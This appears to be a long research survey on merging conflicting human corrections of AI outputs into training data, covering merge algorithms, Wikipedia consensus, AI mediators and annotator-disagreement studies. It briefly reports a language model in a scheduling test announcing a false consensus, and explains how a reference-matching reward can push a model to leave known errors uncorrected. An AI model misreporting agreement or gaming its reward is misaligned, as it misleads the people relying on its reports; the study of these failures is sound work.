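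Khanna and colleagues show that, contrary to what users tend to assume, a long unchanged stretch between two changes doesn't guarantee that diff3 will merge them cleanly, because the program can match the wrong parts of a repetitive text. They do prove that if one person edits only the beginning and the other only the end, the merge is free of conflicts as long as the part in between contains a unit that occurs exactly once in the source text and once in each edited version.

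But a merge without conflicts can still produce a bad text. If one editor in the earlier "three causes" example deletes the first cause and another deletes the last, diff3 can apply both deletions and leave one cause under the heading "two causes".

### When all copies agree on a bad sentence

Online editors such as Google Docs merge changes automatically. Each user types into their own copy, and the software sends their changes to every other copy. It has to ensure *convergence*, which means that copies that have received the same changes contain the same text, even if the changes arrived in a different order.

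*Operational transformation* merges concurrent edits by adjusting their positions. In the phrase "vital important role", A6 inserts "ly" after the fifth character, and A10 deletes characters 7 to 16, which are "important" and the space after it. On A6's copy, the insertion has moved "important" two places to the right, so the software changes A10's instruction to "delete characters 9 to 18". Both copies then read "vitally role".

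A *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT, gives each character a permanent identifier, so positions don't need adjusting. *The Art of the Fugue* (Weidner and Kleppmann, 2023) describes an algorithm of this type. A deletion lists the identifiers of the characters to remove. An insertion attaches new characters to a neighbor. This works even if someone else has deleted that neighbor, because deleted characters remain in the data as invisible markers. A6's "ly" attaches beside the last letter of "vital", and A10's deletion removes "important". Neither change interferes with the other, so every copy shows "Social media plays a vitally role in our lives today".

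Edit-level majority voting with a threshold of two votes produced the same sentence. During a live session the mistake would do little harm, because A6 or A10 would see it and fix it. It is more serious when people correct a text separately and a program merges their work, because the result may become a training target without anyone reading it.

Convergence doesn't even guarantee intact words. *Interleaving anomalies in collaborative text editors* (Kleppmann, Gomes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two people edit the text "Hello!" at the same time. One inserts "Alice" before the exclamation mark and the other "Charlie". Some CRDTs give each new character a number between those of its neighbors and sort the characters by these numbers. Both names get numbers from the same range, so their letters can mix, and both users can end up with "Hello Al Ciharcliee!". Kleppmann and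 colleagues saw this happen in tests of two published algorithms. In the running example, A5's "and" and A8's comma go into the same gap, so these algorithms could produce "vital a,nd important".

Weidner and Kleppmann found that no algorithm can satisfy the 2019 rule against such interleaving. If four people each insert one letter into an empty document and the result is "abcd", then *a* and *c* are interleaved with *b* and *d*, and any other order has the same problem. They also found that the algorithm proposed with the rule doesn't always converge. Weidner and Kleppmann define a weaker rule and prove that one of their algorithms, FugueMax, satisfies it. FugueMax would keep A5's "and" in one piece, but the merged phrase would still be one that neither editor wrote, either "vital, and important" or "vital and, important", depending on arbitrary identifiers.

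### Keeping conflicts visible

Some CRDTs, such as the *multi-value register*, store every value that people wrote at the same time and leave the choice for later. Semenov and Aksenov (2026) point out in *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* that most other CRDTs settle each conflict with a built-in rule, and that users can neither see nor supervise this process.

Semenov and Aksenov propose recording which earlier changes each new change relies on. If someone else cancels one of those earlier changes, the software reports a conflict, and a person can write a new change that replaces the conflicting ones. If the software had a record that A6's "vitally" relies on the word "important", A10's deletion would trigger a report. This would catch linked edits that voting on each edit misses. However, someone has to specify what relies on what, which is much easier in Semenov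 and Aksenov's examples, simple stored values and a calendar event, than in prose. Two people may also resolve the same conflict differently, which creates another conflict.

*Lazy Merging* (Schürmann and Steffen, 2022) proposes keeping conflicting variants in the document while work continues, so that people have more time to resolve them. With Git, the person who starts a merge has to resolve all its conflicts immediately, often without knowing what the others intended. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob add different steps at the same point in a flow chart. Alice merges Bob's work, adds another step elsewhere, and sends the unresolved conflict to Bob, who resolves it. If Alice had been forced to decide alone, she might have put the steps in an arbitrary order or discarded Bob's.

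The software divides a document into cells and reports a conflict if two people change the same cell. Cell size therefore matters in the same way as edit size in voting. If each word is a cell, A6 and A10 changed different cells, and the merged text again contains "a vitally role". If the whole phrase is a cell, both variants remain for the editors to see. Schürmann and Steffen warn that a document with too many unresolved variants becomes incomprehensible, so someone still has to decide when to settle them.

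*Upwelling*, an experimental text editor from the research lab Ink & Switch, relies on people to find conflicts in meaning. The lab interviewed writers and editors before building it. Each person works in a separate draft and merges it when ready. A draft groups related changes under a title, so reviewers can accept or reject them together. A1 could put the deletion of "vital" and the change from "a" to "an" into one draft, so nobody could accidentally accept only one of them.

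The interviews also contain evidence against having everyone edit together from the start. Several writers disliked being watched, especially by senior colleagues, and some switched their devices to airplane mode while they wrote. This favors having people correct the output separately first and discuss the differences afterwards. Their first versions are then independent evidence of what needed changing, because the editors hadn't yet seen each other's work.

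### How groups settle edits

Wikipedia is the best-known example of people reconciling a shared text. Under its consensus policy, an edit stands if nobody disputes it. If someone does, the editors are supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page and look for wording that meets the objections. They are meant to weigh the arguments in light of Wikipedia's policies rather than take a majority vote, and they don't all have to agree.

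Editors sometimes repeatedly undo each other's changes, which Wikipedia calls an *edit war*. To limit this, Wikipedia prohibits anyone from making more than three reverts on the same page within 24 hours. In *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues found that a small number of editors do most of the fighting. Some disputed articles eventually reach consensus, while others remain far from a compromise. The current wording of a disputed article may therefore only show who edited it last. Developers who want training targets from such pages would do better to look for wording that has survived for a long time after a discussion.

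*Wikibench* (2024) describes a system that Wikipedia editors use to build datasets for testing AI tools. Editors label past changes to articles, for example as damaging or harmless. The system keeps each editor's own label alongside a shared label that the group can discuss and change. In a field study, the resulting datasets captured disagreement and uncertainty as well as consensus. The same arrangement would work for corrections, with each editor's version stored beside the reconciled text so that editors can accept the shared version while still disagreeing with it.

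People can also reconcile a text in stages without talking to each other. Bernstein and colleagues (2010) developed Find-Fix-Verify for *Soylent*, a word processor that sends passages to paid online workers. One group of workers marks the parts that need attention, and the program keeps those marked by at least 20% of the group. A second group suggests repairs, and a third votes out the bad ones. The researchers introduced these stages because about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, while others made far more changes than requested.

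Find-Fix-Verify would handle "vital important" well. Eight of the ten editors changed the phrase, so it would easily pass the first stage. The workers in the last stage would see the five repairs side by side and could reject "a vitally role" if a program had suggested it. Their judgments would also show how the versions compare, which ordinary edit logs don't. But the workers don't exchange reasons, so a group that doesn't know about the museum's new hours could still approve the old ones.

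### AI mediators

If discussion takes too long, a language model can write the compromise. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works with small groups of people who disagree on a social or political question.

1. Each member writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group.
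3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner from the predicted rankings.
4. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a revised one.

The research had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer and less biased. The groups' opinions also often moved closer together.

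This design combines a per-editor model with a social-choice rule. Unlike those two alone, it lets the language model propose wording that nobody submitted and lets the members correct the model's mistakes about what they want. A preference of 56% is a modest win, but even a machine that only matched human mediators would be useful because it can serve many groups at once. It is less clear how well the results carry over to corrections. A statement about public policy can leave out a point on which the group is divided, but a mediator for the ten editors has to choose between "plays" and "has been playing" because the sentence needs a verb.

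*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a process that builds agreement between a few people at a time. Each person starts alone with their own ideal text. A mediator picks two groups and proposes a compromise between their texts, and each member decides whether to join a new group that supports it. The process ends when one group contains a majority.

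They tested this with simulated people, whose ideal texts were sentences GPT-3.5 had written about dealing with global warming. For each compromise, GPT-3.5 wrote ten sentences that combined the two groups' texts. A program represented the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, then chose the sentence whose list was closest to the average of the two groups' lists, weighted by group size.

| Mediator's method | Average rounds until a majority agreed |
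|---|---|
| Ten candidates, closest to the average chosen (three different prompts) | 4.8 to 5.5 |
| One candidate | 7.5 |
| Random sentence | 41.8 |

Having a language model combine the texts clearly helped, and choosing among ten candidates helped further. But the simulation also assumed that people like a text more the closer it is in meaning to their own, so it can't show whether real people would accept these compromises. The weighting is another concern, because if nine people meet one, the average lies only a tenth of the way from the nine people's text to the one person's. (The paper's general formula is even less generous. It minimizes the weighted sum of distances, which would leave the larger group's text unchanged.)

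The rules for joining and leaving groups also mattered. Some simulations had not reached a majority after 10,000 rounds when members accepted only texts closer to their ideal than the existing one and could leave a group only if enough of its members approved.

### Models that serve several people

An AI mediator has to remember who wants what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 26 models. In one test, several users with stated levels of authority gave instructions at once. Most models followed instructions less accurately when the users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, but some stronger models lost much less. GLM-5.3, for example, fell from 94% to 91%.

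In another test, a model had to find a meeting time by asking simulated participants about their availability. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80% of the time. Some failures resembled a mediator announcing a false consensus, as when Llama-3-70B declared that everyone agreed although one participant had stated a conflict.

Yang and colleagues then gave four of the models the same scheduling problems with a single organizer who answered for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. The constraints hadn't changed, so much of the difficulty came from dealing with several people. Using a weaker model to simulate the participants also lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

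The instruction test is less informative about compromise because its correct answer was to obey the person with the most authority. A model that found wording acceptable to everyone would have received no credit for it. The test did suggest that job titles might bias a mediator. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points when the researchers gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles, even though they stated this clearly. The other three models showed no clear change. A developer who uses a model to reconcile corrections can avoid this problem by removing names and job titles first.

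### Cost, persistence and bland compromises

Reconciling every text would take a lot of editors' time. If ten editors spent two minutes discussing each of the 1,312 sentences in Bryant and Ng's essays, they would add about 437 person-hours to the original correction work. Most AI outputs also have only one editor, a user with no reason to discuss the text with anyone else.

A developer can reduce the editors' work by merging compatible edits automatically and sending them only the conflicts. Two or three editors may be enough for each conflict. Editors can also agree on rules instead of settling each sentence separately. If they decide to cut one of two adjectives that mean nearly the same thing, the developer can apply that rule to every similar phrase. Rules work best when the same conflict comes up often, but they would not have corrected the museum's opening hours.

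Another objection is that discussion favors people with more time, confidence or status. Wikipedia's limit on reverts slows persistent editors, but they can return the next day. Ink & Switch avoided part of this problem by assuming that collaborators trust each other, unlike parties negotiating a contract. People who correct a chatbot's answers about politics may lack that trust.

Having editors give their reasons anonymously in writing would make status matter less, but fluency and free time would still matter. A developer can also give the same versions to a second group that hasn't seen the first group's discussion. If the two groups often write different texts, the outcome depends heavily on who took part, and the developer shouldn't treat either text as the consensus. When neither group can agree on a text, a paragraph vote like those Finanser and Talmon studied at least gives each member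 a defined influence.

Compromises can also be bland. Suppose one editor changes a medical answer to "You can drink alcohol with this medicine" and another changes it to "Don't drink alcohol with this medicine". Both might accept "Be careful with alcohol", but the patient still wouldn't know whether to have a drink. At least one editor is wrong, so they should check the evidence. Maximizing approval gives an AI mediator no incentive to suggest this unless someone in the group asks for it.

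Blandness is less of a problem when the editors want different things and the text has to serve all of them. But the editors need to be able to leave a conflict unresolved. A group that must always agree on a text will sometimes settle on one that takes no position, and a model trained on many such texts will learn to write that way.

### Keeping the discussion in the training data

Developers usually keep only the final text, but the rest of the record can be useful for training. Suppose the ten editors settle on "Social media plays a vital role in our lives today". By choosing it over each of the seven other changed versions, they supply some of the comparisons that the original corrections lack.

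The editors' reasons help a model learn when to apply an edit. If the editors deleted "important" because it repeats "vital", the same deletion is wrong in a sentence without "vital". If A1 objected that "vital" exaggerates, a model could learn to check such claims instead of preferring shorter phrases. A developer could train a model to write the reason before the correction, or use the recorded discussions to train a better mediator.

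Saving the rejected versions also lets people reopen a decision. Schürmann and Steffen's software permanently records conflicts and how people resolved them, whereas Git normally saves only the merged result. If a company later changes its style guide, it can find the decisions based on the old one and choose again among the saved versions, without asking people to correct the texts a second time.

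These records can mislead a model if the developer treats every losing version as bad. "A vitally important role" lost in this imagined discussion, but it is correct English, and a model trained to avoid it would learn a rule that no editor proposed. By contrast, "Social media plays a vital important role" should count as worse in almost any context. The editors can prevent this confusion by noting whether each version they passed over was faulty or they just liked another one better.

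## Are conflicting edits errors, equally good alternatives or real disagreements?

In the sentence that opens with "To put it in the nutshell", eight of the ten editors changed "the" to "a", A3 wrote "In summary" instead, and A6 left the phrase alone. Bryant and Ng could not tell whether A6 found the wording tolerable or had overlooked it among so much text. Overruling A6 by vote is right if A6 overlooked an error, but it imposes the other editors' standard if A6 thought the phrase was fine.

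Edits can conflict because an editor made a mistake, because the text has several good corrections, or because the editors want different things from it. Voting and reliability weights work well for mistakes, since careful editors who work separately seldom make the same mistake. When there are several good corrections, training on all of them works well, because users get a good text whichever one the model writes. Separate models and collective choice are better suited to real disagreements, because somebody would reject any single text.

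A method can do harm when the conflict has a different cause from the one it is designed for. In the running example, majority voting left "vital important" unchanged because the editors were split among five good ways of fixing it. Training on every edit reproduces mistakes as often as editors make them. Weighting editors by reliability can penalize someone for preferring shorter answers than most colleagues do.

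### Would each editor accept the other's version?

A developer can often tell these cases apart by showing two editors both versions and asking whether they would leave each one as it is if the model had written it.

| Answers | Likely explanation | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Both editors accept both versions | Equally good alternatives | Train on either version or on both |
| Both accept the same version and reject the other | An error in the rejected version | Voting, reliability weights |
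| Each accepts only their own | A real disagreement, or a mistake that one editor still believes | Separate models, collective choice, discussion |
| One accepts both, the other only their own | One editor is stricter | Use the version that both accept |

In the running example, A2 and A6 would probably accept each other's repairs, "a vital role" and "a vitally important role". A7, who changed nothing, might see either version and admit to having missed the repetition. In that case, leaving the phrase alone was an error, and the repairs are several good alternatives. Editors can sensibly vote on whether to change the phrase, but voting between the repairs would not remove a mistake.

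When each editor rejects the other's version, the developer also needs their reasons. The two people who disagreed about drinking alcohol with a medicine would each defend their own version, but medical evidence could show that one of them is wrong. No evidence could settle a dispute between someone who wants bullet points and someone who wants paragraphs.

The wording of the question matters too. If the developer asks only whether a version is acceptable, polite editors will say yes to nearly everything, and most conflicts will look like good alternatives. Asking editors whether they would leave the text unchanged is stricter and matches what they do in ordinary work.

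### How many good corrections a sentence has

One person's corrections had an average F0.5 of 45.9 when scored against one other editor's. Scored against the closest of several editors, the average rose to 56.7 with two editors, 61.8 with three and 72.6 with nine. Bryant and Ng conclude that many apparent disagreements are valid alternatives. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't prove it, because a larger group also makes it more likely that somebody else missed the same error, and a shared omission raises the score too.

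Scores against nine editors varied by type of error. Corrections of noun number and subject–verb agreement scored just under 90, corrections of articles scored slightly lower, and corrections of word choice, word order and conjunctions scored lowest. Correcting a noun's number usually means adding or removing an "s", whereas a poorly chosen word may have many good replacements. The editors also differed more in how often they corrected word choice (212 to 623 edits each) than subject–verb agreement (95 to 162).

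When only one or two corrections are possible, a mismatch is more likely to be a mistake. But A3's "social media play" may not be one, because some careful writers treat "media" as a plural, and A3 might defend the verb if asked.

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, collected many more versions of each sentence. They had 50 online workers correct each of 52 sentences from the same essays, all at most 15 words long. The workers were native speakers and were told to correct only what was necessary and leave style alone. Choshen and Abend used how often corrections recurred to estimate how many different ones people would eventually write. They did the same for text simplification, with workers rewriting 47 sentences in simpler language.

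| Corrections written by | Grammar: number per sentence | Grammar: share of all versions | Simplification: number per sentence | Simplification: share of all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 10% of people | 1.4 | 37% | 0.1 | 2% |
| at least 1% | 8.7 | 58% | 4.7 | 14% |
| at least 0.1% | 74 | 75% | 111 | 42% |
| anyone | 1,351 | 100% | 2,636 | 100% |

The totals extrapolate far beyond the 50 versions per sentence, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Most of the rare corrections were not mistakes, since three other workers who judged whether corrections were valid approved even the rarest ones 78% of the time. The comparison with simplification shows that people agree exactly much less often when they have more freedom. Someone improving an AI model's explanation probably has at least as much freedom as someone simplifying a sentence.

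One of the sentences with the most varied corrections was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." The 50 workers produced 44 different versions, one of which contains the new error "may have be prone". In some versions, the relatives have the same chance of getting a disease, while in others they may get the same kind of disease. A judge who sees one version at a time can approve them all, even though they make different claims. Only the student who wrote the sentence knows which claim was intended.

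Developers who treat good alternatives as errors can teach a model to leave mistakes alone. Suppose a model earns a reward only when its output matches one of the collected versions. Choshen and Abend show that it does better by changing nothing if

*p*(correct) · *p*(coverage) < 1 − *p*(detect)

where *p*(detect) is the probability that the phrase really is wrong, *p*(correct) is the probability that the model finds a valid correction, and *p*(coverage) is the probability that the collected versions include it. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, a correction earns the reward 8% of the time and leaving the phrase alone earns it 10% of the time. The model should therefore ignore an error it is 90% sure of. If the versions covered half of the valid corrections, correcting the phrase would succeed 40% of the time.

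The correction systems of that period changed far fewer words than people did. When Choshen and Abend used more human versions to choose among one system's 100 candidate corrections, the chosen texts contained more changes.

### How often editors make mistakes

Choshen and Abend's judges still rejected about a fifth of the rarest corrections. For the dataset *MuCGEC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), three people corrected each of 7,063 sentences by learners of Chinese. A senior annotator then accepted, rejected or repaired their corrections and could add new ones. Sentences had an average of 2.3 accepted versions, and about 78% of the sentences that needed correction had more than one.

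The researchers also examined 300 rejected corrections. The editor had left an error in the sentence in 57% of them, introduced a new error in 32% and changed the meaning in 11%. The editors' submissions had an average F0.5 of 72 against the accepted versions, so mistakes and good alternatives were both common in the data.

Uncorrected errors are the hardest of these mistakes to establish, because a stricter reviewer will find more of them. The editors could contest a rejection, which led to useful discussions, but the reviewer made the final decision.

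Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues (2018), in *WikiAtomicEdits*, separated mistakes from differences in meaning. They took phrases that Wikipedia editors had added to sentences and asked other people where each phrase belonged. For English, people chose the original position 66% of the time. They then classified 100 sentences in which at least one person had chosen a different position. The change in position made no difference to the meaning in 49 sentences, a minor or ambiguous difference in 13, and a significant difference in 22. The other 16 were annotators' mistakes.

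Edits can differ in meaning without reflecting a real disagreement. In one example, people had to insert "in 1964" into a sentence saying that a woman moved to Australia and attended a university there. The date applies to the move or to her studies, depending on where it is inserted. Someone who puts it in the wrong place may not know her biography and would accept a correction when shown a source.

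### Agreeing on the problem but not the place

Professional editors of longer texts often disagree about which passages to change. In *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), Mita, Sakaguchi and colleagues had three professional editors separately revise the titles, abstracts and introductions of 64 research papers on language technology. Agreement on where to edit averaged 0.32, but when two or more editors changed the same or overlapping passages, their agreement on the correction was 0.83.

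The second number measures how often the editors gave their edits the same label, such as "grammar" or "clarity", not how often they wrote the same words. Two editors can both mark a sentence as unclear and rewrite it in incompatible ways.

The low agreement on where to edit also has several possible causes. An editor who leaves a paragraph alone may approve of it, may have missed a problem, or may consider the problem too small to fix. These papers had already passed peer review and contained few obvious errors, so the editors relied heavily on their own judgment. The editors of the student essays chose the same places far more often, partly because each had nine colleagues, rather than two, who might edit the same place.

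### Several editors on the same AI output

Recent studies in which several people edit the same AI output are hard to find. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) introduces LAMP, a collection of 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by three language models. Eighteen trained writers made 8,035 edits to the paragraphs and sorted them into seven categories, such as "cliché" or "purple prose". But only 50 of the paragraphs had three editors.

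On those 50, one writer made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two made 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they chose was 0.57, where 1 means that one writer's choices lay entirely within another's. It fell to 0.23 when the categories also had to match, so the writers agreed fairly often that a passage was weak, but much less often on what was wrong with it.

The categories may exaggerate this disagreement because they overlap. For example, all three writers objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and the third called it redundant, and both criticisms are reasonable. One writer shortened it to "The numbers stared back", one deleted it, and one replaced it with a new image of numbers racing upwards. The shorter phrase and the deletion look like good alternatives, but a writer who wants plain prose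 might well reject the new image.

Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, one edited by a writer and one edited by a language model. Three writers judged each set. They ranked the writer's version first 65% of the time and agreed moderately with each other (Kendall's W was 0.505, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement). This suggests that writers often prefer another writer's edits to the original. But none of them judged a paragraph they had edited, and no set included versions by two different writers.

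Translators' corrections can also differ because of what the editing tool shows them. In the main part of their experiment, Sarti and colleagues had twelve professionals per language correct the same machine translations, some with possible errors highlighted and some without. Agreement between these groups on which characters to edit averaged 73%. Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than twice as much as those who didn't, whereas Dutch translators who saw them edited a third less. A developer who pooled these corrections could mistake the effect of the highlights for a difference of opinion.

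The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and wrong numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than those without them, so some of the differences came from missed errors.

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares translators with experts in language technology. The experts edited the translations more, scoring over ten points higher on a measure of edits relative to text length. This may be because translators are used to guidelines for correcting machine output. If so, the two groups disagreed more about the task than about the translations, and clearer instructions would remove much of the conflict.

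### Taste and error in preferences

There is much more evidence about conflicting comparisons than about conflicting edits. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues analyzed two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of AI responses. They counted a pair as divergent if people preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. They found that 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 were divergent.

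The researchers then examined samples of divergent pairs and assigned each pair one or more causes. The table lists some of these causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

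Taste and unclear requests were much more common than errors. This is good evidence against treating every minority preference as noise, but the researchers had to infer the causes because they had not made the choices themselves. Three of them labeled the same examples and agreed only moderately (0.59 and 0.58 on Cohen's kappa).

Someone who prefers the shorter of two answers may also be happy with the longer one. The strength of people's preferences helps to separate such cases from real disagreements. In fewer than half of the divergent test pairs, each response had someone who significantly preferred it (74 of 178 pairs in MultiPref and 69 of 147 in HelpSteer2). Even people with a strong preference may still accept the other response.

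An ordinary reward model doesn't separate the pairs of responses people agree on from those they diverge on. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on the majority's choices in MultiPref, it gave the response it scored higher an average 0.79 probability of being preferred when people agreed and 0.80 when they diverged. Training on every individual choice lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.66. A reward model that predicted a range of scores identified divergent pairs better.

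Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, looked for requests with several correct answers. Three annotators found 106 such requests among 150 examples and estimated how many people in ten would prefer each response. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.57 when several answers were correct and at 0.80 when only one was. Good alternatives therefore seem common in preference data, and reward models handle them less well.

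### When people review each other's work

In most of these studies, someone other than the editors interpreted the differences. Choshen and Abend used separate judges, *MuCGEC* used a senior reviewer, and the researchers classified the disagreements in *WikiAtomicEdits* and *Diverging Preferences*. An outside judge can tell whether two versions are both good English, but not whether each editor would accept the other's version.

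The study closest to the acceptance test, *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), looked at error marks instead of rewritten text. Professional translators reviewed machine translations in which errors were already marked. The marks were sometimes their own and sometimes a colleague's, and the translators didn't know which. They could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones.

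They kept 81% of their own marks for Chinese–English translations and 83% for English–German, compared with 62% and 67% of a colleague's marks. They therefore changed or deleted 17–19% of their own marks and 33–38% of a colleague's. If people are about as inconsistent with a colleague's work as with their own, inconsistency explains roughly half of the colleague's rejected marks. A test that shows editors only other people's versions would count all of these rejections as disagreement.

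Omissions were common too. When translators reviewed their own work, they added 30 to 41 new marks for every 100 existing ones. Leaving a passage alone the first time is therefore weak evidence that an editor approves of it.

Acceptance can be just as misleading. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document per language pair. On average, the translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One translator left 79% unchanged. People who accept whatever they are shown would make many conflicts look like good alternatives.

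*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) provides further evidence that some disagreements are slips. Four or five people answered the same questions or rated the same film reviews, then revised their own and each other's answers. Agreement rose on all three tasks, but some of the rise may have come from people adopting a colleague's answer without being convinced by it.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) addresses part of this problem. Four annotators labeled how pairs of sentences were related and explained each label. In a second round, they judged their own and their colleagues' labels and explanations. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it now rejected it, and as valid if they still approved of it, even when colleagues had chosen differently. The same design would work for edits.

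### An experiment with edited AI outputs

Suppose five people separately edit each of 200 AI answers and give a reason for every edit. Two weeks later, each editor sees seven versions of each answer, in random order and without names: the five edited versions, the model's original, and one in which the researchers planted a harmful edit. For each version, the editor says whether they would leave it as it is (yes, no or unsure) and marks any passage they would change.

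The researchers need the marks to apply the acceptance test to each conflict separately, because an editor might reject a long answer over one comma. Clinical experts judged single edits in a similar way in *Actionable Feedback* (2026), rating simulated changes to AI-written hospital summaries as reasonable, unreasonable or unsure.

Each editor's answers about their own version would measure inconsistency, as in Riley and colleagues' study. Answers about the planted edit would show which editors accept almost anything. The researchers could then show half of the editors the reasons behind each version and have everyone answer again. If the editors who read the reasons change their minds more often than those who didn't, the reasons probably revealed mistakes or missing facts. Conflicts that remain after both editors know each other's reasons are the most likely to be real disagreements.

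The researchers should also repeat part of the experiment with more specific instructions. An editor who knows that an answer is for a patient with no medical training may no longer object to a colleague's simpler wording. If many conflicts disappear, the developer needs better instructions more than a better rule for combining versions.

The second round would require 7,000 judgments, or about 117 hours at one minute each. It would let the researchers compare 2,000 pairs of editors' versions and learn which kinds of edit tend to produce which kind of conflict. A developer could then treat similar edits in ordinary logs accordingly, for example by voting on corrected dates but keeping several versions of a rewritten introduction.

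## Whose edits count, and can the rule be gamed?

Every way of combining two editors' conflicting corrections sets how much each editor counts, even if nobody chose those weights deliberately.

### One vote per edit, per version or per person

Suppose three people correct emails written by the same model. Ana corrects many emails lightly, Chloe corrects a few heavily, and Ben is in between. The last three columns show each person's share of the total weight.

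| Editor | Emails corrected | Edits per email | One vote per edit | One vote per version | One vote per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 1 | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Ben | 30 | 2 | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Chloe | 10 | 18 | 60% | 10% | 33% |

If Ana always makes emails more casual and Chloe always makes them more formal, Chloe has a majority when each edit counts once, but Ana has a majority when each version counts once. If each person gets one vote, the outcome depends on Ben.

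To give everyone the same total weight, a developer can multiply the loss on each edit by 1/(*n*·*m*), where *n* is the number of outputs that person corrected and *m* is the number of edits in the version. Each of Ana's edits then has a weight of 1/60 and each of Chloe's 1/180. But a person who corrected one email then counts as much as a person who corrected a thousand, although one email is poor evidence of what anybody wants in general. A reasonable compromise is to cap the number of versions that count per person. With a cap of 20, Ana and Ben each have 40% of the weight and Chloe has 20%.

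In Bryant and Ng's data, all ten editors corrected the same essays, so counting by version and counting by person both give each editor 10% of the weight. Counting by edit gives 14.8% to A1, who made the most edits, and 6.3% to A7, who made the fewest. The imbalance is larger for some kinds of edit. A1 made 431 of the 808 changes to pronoun form, more than the other nine editors combined.

The 2014 grammar-correction competition used another weighting. Its answer key included only the corrections of its two official annotators, A3 and A7, who were among the lightest editors, and left out those of the other eight. The choice of annotators matters for the competing systems, because 40% of the best system's corrections matched A1's and only 25% matched A7's.

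Pooling comparisons also implicitly gives more weight to people who supply more of the labels. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study people whose benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of its features. They prove that a model trained on these people's pooled comparisons benefits each of them as much, on average, as the much simpler procedure of randomly picking one of the people who labeled each question and following that person's choice. Someone who supplied 30% of the labels on every question in effect decides 30% of the answers. The proof assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as in the training data.

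### What an unchanged passage means

Voting on edits counts an unchanged passage as approved, even if the editor overlooked a problem or had no time to fix it. Imitation goes further and trains the model to reproduce every unchanged word, including words in paragraphs the editor skipped.

Counting unchanged text as approval can reverse a majority. Suppose 60% of editors would object to a phrase if they noticed it, but only half of them notice. Then 30% change the phrase and 70% leave it, including the 30% who would have objected but missed it. A majority vote keeps the phrase, although most editors would have wanted it changed.

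If the developer knows how often editors notice a problem, they can correct for missed problems by dividing the share who changed the phrase by the share who noticed it. Here, 0.3/0.5 gives back the 60%. The developer can estimate how often editors notice problems by planting errors, but people notice a misspelling more easily than a false claim, so each kind of error needs its own estimate. The method also assumes that everyone who notices a problem fixes it, which a user in a hurry may not do.

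Bryant and Ng's editors had about 45 minutes for a 600-word essay, but five of the ten still left "genetic testing result" unchanged in the "nutshell" sentence. The other five changed it in three different ways. If leaving the phrase unchanged counts as approval, the original wording is easily the most popular. But if some of the editors who left it unchanged overlooked it, "test results", with three votes, may have more support than the count suggests.

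A developer can look for signs that an editor read a passage. An editor who changed the word next to a phrase has probably read the phrase, and a button for approving a paragraph would remove most of the doubt. Without such signs, it is safer to count an unchanged passage as an abstention than as a vote to keep it. In imitation training, that means leaving the passage out of the loss.

Users also vary in how much care they take. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting unvetted users' comparisons by their estimated quality. The developer still has to define quality, and the definition depends on why the edits matter.

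### Three roles for an editor's judgment

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that people's judgments can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training with a reward model of the kind described earlier. In the *extension* role, editors stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every output. In the *evidence* role, their judgments are evidence about a fact or about what a community wants. In the *authority* role, they have a right to decide because of who they are, as jurors and legislators do.

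The roles lead to different weights.

| Role of a correction | Who should edit | Whose edits count more | What a disagreement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgment | people who can predict what the developer would want | those who agree with the developer | a mistake by someone |
| Evidence about a fact | people who know the subject | those who are more often right | a mistake by someone |
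| Evidence about a community's wishes | a representative sample | nobody, except to make up for gaps in the sample | part of the result |
| Authority over the output | a random or representative group | nobody, unless fairness to a minority requires it | a matter for a vote |

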